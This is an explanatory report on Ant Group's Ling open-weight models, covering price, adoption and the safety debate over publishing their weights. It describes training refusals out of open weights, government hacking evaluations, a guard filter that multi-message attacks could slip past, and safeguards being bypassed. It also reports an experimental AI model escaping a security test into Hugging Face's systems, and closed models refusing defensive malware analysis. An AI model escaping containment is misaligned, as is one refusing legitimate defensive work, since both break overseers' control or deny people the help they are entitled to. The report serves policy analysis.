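Reasoning also delays the answer. Ling-3.1-flash produces about 210 tokens a second, and in Ant's own simulation of business requests the first token arrived after 0.6 seconds. But Artificial Analysis measured about 46 seconds before the first token of the answer, which comes after the reasoning.

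Ant's prices are low, but not clearly lower than DeepSeek's. Artificial Analysis lists an average of 5 cents per million tokens for Ling-3.0-flash and 19 cents for Ling-3.1-flash, assuming that most of the input repeats earlier text and so qualifies for a discount. On the same assumption, the prices in Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (max)* average about 6 cents. ModelIndex.ai's *Ling 3.0 Tiny API Pricing & Speed* (2026) gives a much lower price for Ling-3.1-flash on 5 November, equivalent to at most 9 cents. One of the two listings may reflect a temporary discount. Either way, Ant has little room to undercut DeepSeek.

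Ant also uses free access to attract developers, as with the two-week trials and the anonymous "Elephant Alpha" test on OpenRouter. Vercel offers a free version of Ling-3.0-flash for testing and a paid one for regular use. Ling-3.0-tiny can run on a laptop, where Ant earns nothing from it. Even through the API, a million input tokens and a million output tokens cost a total of 6 cents. Such a model is hardly a business in itself, but it can bring in developers who later pay for a larger one.

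### Finance and health

Ant has a clearer advantage in the fields where it already has customers. The finance version of Ling-3.0-flash has the same architecture and size as the original, TechNode reported, so Ant could adapt an existing model. For Ling-3.1-flash, inclusionAI highlights finance, office work and HealthBench Professional, a test of medical tasks.

Ling-3.2-flash adds the ability to interpret medical images. According to Ant's figures, reported in *百灵大模型 Ling 3.2 Flash 发布* (杨, 2026), it scored about 2 to 6 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on three visual tests. None of these tests is medical, and Anthropic had already released Opus 5.5.

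In one of Ant's published finance tests, a model has to carry out customers' requests in a simulated bank. Ling-3.0-flash scored 28%, second only to Claude Sonnet 4.6 among the models Ant compared. A model that fails nearly three tasks in four is too unreliable to serve bank customers unsupervised, but it could draft answers for staff to check. Ant can try this in its own businesses without first having to sell the model to another company.

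### Who uses the models?

Ling appears to have far fewer outside users than Qwen or DeepSeek, based on the available figures. On 5 November 2026, ModelIndex.ai recorded 569 likes and 14,700 Hugging Face downloads for Ling-3.0-tiny; Hugging Face download counts normally cover the past month. Ling-3.0-flash had about 12,200 downloads in one month after its August release. In October, inclusionAI's account had 3,230 followers.

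In September 2025, Alibaba counted more than 600 million downloads of its open models and more than 170,000 models that others had derived from them. The download total covers a whole family over two years, so it is not directly comparable with one month of one model, but the difference is too large for the counting method to explain. Twenty Ling models with 15,000 downloads a month each would reach only 3.6 million in a year. DeepSeek's R1 passed 10,000 likes about five weeks after its release in January 2025.

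Download counts are a rough guide to use, because one company may download a model once and serve thousands of people, while an automated test may fetch it every day. They also leave out ModelScope, which matters more in China. There is no comparable count of models derived from Ling.

The best sign of demand for Ling comes from OpenRouter. 王 reported that Ling-3.0-flash rose from ninth to sixth in a ranking by tokens processed, apparently OpenRouter's, within five days of its launch in July. On 29 July its traffic was 0.5% below that of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Ling-3.0-flash was free at the time, however, and no figures are available for its share once people had to pay.

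Other companies have also shown little interest in hosting Ant's smallest model, Ling-3.0-tiny. In early November, the only provider ModelIndex.ai listed for it was Ant Digital, Ant's own technology business. Ant's models may well have more users inside its own apps than outside them, but Ant has not published how much those apps use Ling.

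## Is it safe to publish trillion-parameter weights?

Once Ant has published a model's weights, it cannot take them back. A company that offers a model only through an API can watch for misuse, ban accounts, fix a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. Ant can do none of this when people run Ling on their own machines. The MIT License does not forbid harmful uses, and a licence that did would do little to stop criminals.

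The safeguards inside a model are also easy to remove. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help breaking into a computer network. This training is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so people who have the weights can train the refusals away. This matters little if the model can't do much harm, so the dispute is about models good enough at hacking or biology to give a malicious user real help.

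### How good are open models at hacking?

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* paired each open model with an older closed one that did about as well on the same tests, and measured the lag as the time between their release dates. The lag was four to seven months for DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

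The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for a technically minded novice to problems for someone with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

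AISI trusts the network result less because it has few such networks and a model can stall because it loses track of a long task. The networks also had no defenders. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the real lag may be slightly shorter. It also warned that closed models had made a large jump in April 2026, and that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match that jump.

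The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 at hacking. But in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model earned only 21% of the available points on a test of building attacks against the Chrome browser's engine, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57%.

Evaluators disagree more about GLM-5.2's safeguards. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found that the model refused none of its offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that were openly malicious, but none of ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack without stating a malicious purpose.

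The wording of the requests probably explains much of the difference, and a real attacker can leave out the purpose. CAISI also treats its results as a lower bound on misuse because it tested the model with refusals intact. A model's capabilities therefore matter more than its refusals when its weights are open.

### What is known about Ant's models?

None of these results covers Ling or Ring. AISI chose candidates for the best open-weight model at hacking, and Ling's general scores have been lower than those of the leading Chinese models, so its lag is probably longer than seven months. That inference relies on general ability, which can differ from hacking skill. For example, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as equal to a December 2025 model overall, but to a February 2026 model at hacking.

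Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tests models for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and behaviour that could make them hard to control. In August 2026 its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The platform covered 15 developers when it began in 2025. In its main findings then, Concordia highlighted the Chinese model families DeepSeek, Qwen, MiniMax and Tencent's Hunyuan, but not Ling.

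Ant's inclusionAI publishes *SingGuard-2b-GGUF*, a small model that checks text and images against a safety policy. The operator supplies the policy when the model runs, so a bank and a children's app could apply different rules without retraining it.

Ant's AI Security Lab has also released SingGuard-NSFA, which screens an AI agent's incoming requests and its responses before the agent acts on them. Ant Group's *SingGuard NSFA 2B GGUF* lists 160 kinds of dangerous request and 25 kinds of dangerous response. Ant Group reports that the largest version, with 9 billion parameters, takes about 50 milliseconds per check. The filter checks one exchange at a time, so it could miss an attack spread over several harmless-looking messages.

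These filters help a company run an agent safely, but the objection to open weights remains because someone who means harm will not install them. Even a good refusal score for Ling itself would prove little, since an attacker can alter the model to remove its refusals. It would be more useful to measure what Ling can do without them.

Ant was not among the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish a framework stating which risks they would consider intolerable. Ant's absence is weak evidence about its practices, since inclusionAI did not exist yet. Signing is also weak evidence, because Zhipu signed but, The Next Web reported, published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

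### Do a trillion parameters make a model more dangerous?

Larger models are harder to run. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, a trillion weights take up about 2 terabytes. SGLang's guide to running *Ling-2.5-1T* therefore requires at least two servers with eight GPUs each. Sixteen Nvidia H200 GPUs, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, hold about 2.26 terabytes, so the weights alone fill almost nine-tenths of the memory.

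Such hardware costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy, but an attacker can rent it. Sixteen chips would cost 440 yuan (a little over $60) an hour at the rate Ant's Ling Team gave in 2025 for its fastest chip. That price would deter casual attackers but not a ransomware gang.

Compression lowers the cost further. At 8 bits per weight, the model shrinks to 1 terabyte. Compressing it by the same ratio as Ling-3.1-flash would reduce it to about 550 gigabytes, which would fit on one server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs.

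An attacker can also pay another company to run an open model. AISI estimated that, at listed prices, one long attempt on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. But the hosting company could then monitor the attacker, so the cost of hardware still offers some protection against people who need secrecy.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to what a model can do. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3 because it considered the model too capable at hacking, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it has 320 billion parameters, less than a third as many as Ling-1T. A rule for trillion-parameter models would cover Ant's older flagships but not the much smaller Ling-3.0-flash, which Ant presents as at least their equal.

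### The European Union's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act bases its risk threshold on training compute instead of size. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The maker must then notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. Makers of open-source models are normally exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, but not if their model poses systemic risk. Under the Act's timetable, these duties began in August 2025 and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026.

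A common estimate of training compute is 6 × active parameters × training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active weight for each token, with two used to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Ling-1T has 51 billion active parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens, which gives about 6.1 × 10²⁴ operations, well under the threshold. SGLang lists 63 billion active parameters and 29 trillion tokens for Ling-2.5-1T, which gives about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, 10% over the threshold.

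Ling-2.5-1T is close enough to the threshold that the details of its training matter. If Ant made it by continuing to train Ling-1T, only the last 9 trillion tokens used the larger number of active parameters, and the total falls to about 9.5 × 10²⁴. The formula also leaves out the later reinforcement learning, which could raise the total again. Only Ant has the records to determine whether the model exceeds the threshold. If a model does exceed it, its maker may still argue to the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk.

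Ant's newer models are probably further from the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Ling-3.1-flash has 25 billion active parameters, so it would have needed about 67 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, more than twice as many as Ling-2.5-1T. Ling-3.0-flash, with 5.1 billion active parameters, would have needed more than 300 trillion. As Ant gets more ability out of each operation, the threshold becomes less useful for identifying its most capable models.

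### The case for publishing

AISI depends on open weights for some of its safety research. Outsiders can examine what happens inside an open model, which an API rarely allows. Hospitals and banks can run one without sending their data to the developer. A business that builds on one can keep using its copy even if the provider changes or withdraws the model.

Open models have also helped defenders. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with American commercial models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code (Peter Hall, 2026, *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*). It used a Chinese open-weight model instead, which The Next Web identified as GLM-5.2.

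Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this overstates the benefit, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Both arguments are plausible, since a security company with skilled staff can use a new model at once, but many of the likely victims have no such staff.

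The computer scientist Ion Stoica told Hall that he objects to leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. He also doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable models from malicious users elsewhere. Keeping models closed doesn't fully prevent misuse either. The Next Web reported that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can repair those models for every user, which Ant could not do with Ling.

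A simpler defence of publishing the models Ant has released so far is that GLM-5.3 is free to download under the same licence and has a stronger record at hacking, so a criminal gains little from Ling. This defence fails if Ling catches up. It also can't justify releasing the strongest open model, which is the release that matters most.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) favours deciding how widely to release a model by testing its risks, rather than choosing between fully open and fully closed. This would suit Ant well, because it could release a model at once if the model can't help a novice attacker, and hold back a more capable one for further tests. Ant would have to publish results for dangerous abilities as well as useful ones, or let someone else measure them.

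### China's policy

The Chinese government could stop Ant from publishing weights. In a speech at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for open source and openness, but he also called for security and "controllability", and ended by asking for better protection against loss of control over AI. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that people who took the speech as an unqualified endorsement of openness ignored the rest of it. He concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

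Webster thinks officials may feel they have time, because the Americans will probably be the first to face any new kind of problem caused by advanced AI, and China can then block its own next releases. He also points out that an attacker needs skill and computing power as well as a model. He expects Beijing to step in only when risks that it cannot reduce in other ways outweigh the economic and reputational benefits.

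According to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, Reuters reported nine days before Xi spoke that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on overseas access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release.

In August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Selected security partners tested the model during the delay, before Z.ai published it under the MIT License. This gave defenders a short head start but no lasting protection. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of such attacks.

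Ant could use its own two-week gap between API launch and weights for safety tests, without delaying its releases any further.

On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding security flaws.

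Observers disagree about how much the draft would change. *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) predicted two weeks before the draft that China's most powerful models would probably not stay free to download. CNAS saw a possible shift away from open weights in the draft. In September, Concordia AI examined how China weighs the risks and benefits of open models, and in October it wrote that the controls were "not the end of open weight".

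Ant's exposure depends on how officials apply the final rules. The proposed controls target top-ranked foundation models and advanced agents, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), so they might spare Ling, given its rankings. Another provision could affect Ant more than most labs. It would prohibit exports of core technology from large models trained on "national key sensitive data", according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Ant handles payments and health services for a large part of China's population, but it has not disclosed its pretraining data, so outsiders cannot tell whether this provision would apply to any of its models.

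The exception for APIs would also give Ant a reason to keep its larger models on its own servers. This might help explain why Ant has not published the weights of Ling-3.2-flash, which it launched about three weeks after the draft appeared, but Ant has not linked the two.

### American proposals

The United States has much less power over Ant. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes an order of 12 June that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to two of its Claude models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off worldwide. Nobody could switch off Ling-1T worldwide. Khawam argues that export controls can still work for open weights, but only at the right chokepoints. In Ant's case, one might be Hugging Face, an American company that the US government could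 order to remove Ling. The copies on Alibaba's ModelScope and those that people had already downloaded would remain.

In July, reports spread that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. An industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), defended open models by pointing to the open-source software that underlies most of the internet. According to CEPA's *America’s AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, Nvidia, Meta and more than 20 other companies signed the letter, which opposed a ban, and OpenAI joined days later.

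Anthropic responded that it had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. That leaves open who decides which capabilities are dangerous. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain closed models, but The Next Web reported that it did not yet cover open ones.

Other proposals aim to help America compete with Chinese open models. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American labs that build open models meeting set standards of performance and safety. Hedlin also suggests that closed labs sell open labs the right to train on closed models' outputs. These measures could give American companies an alternative to Chinese models, but they would not make Ling safer or stop Ant from publishing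 it.
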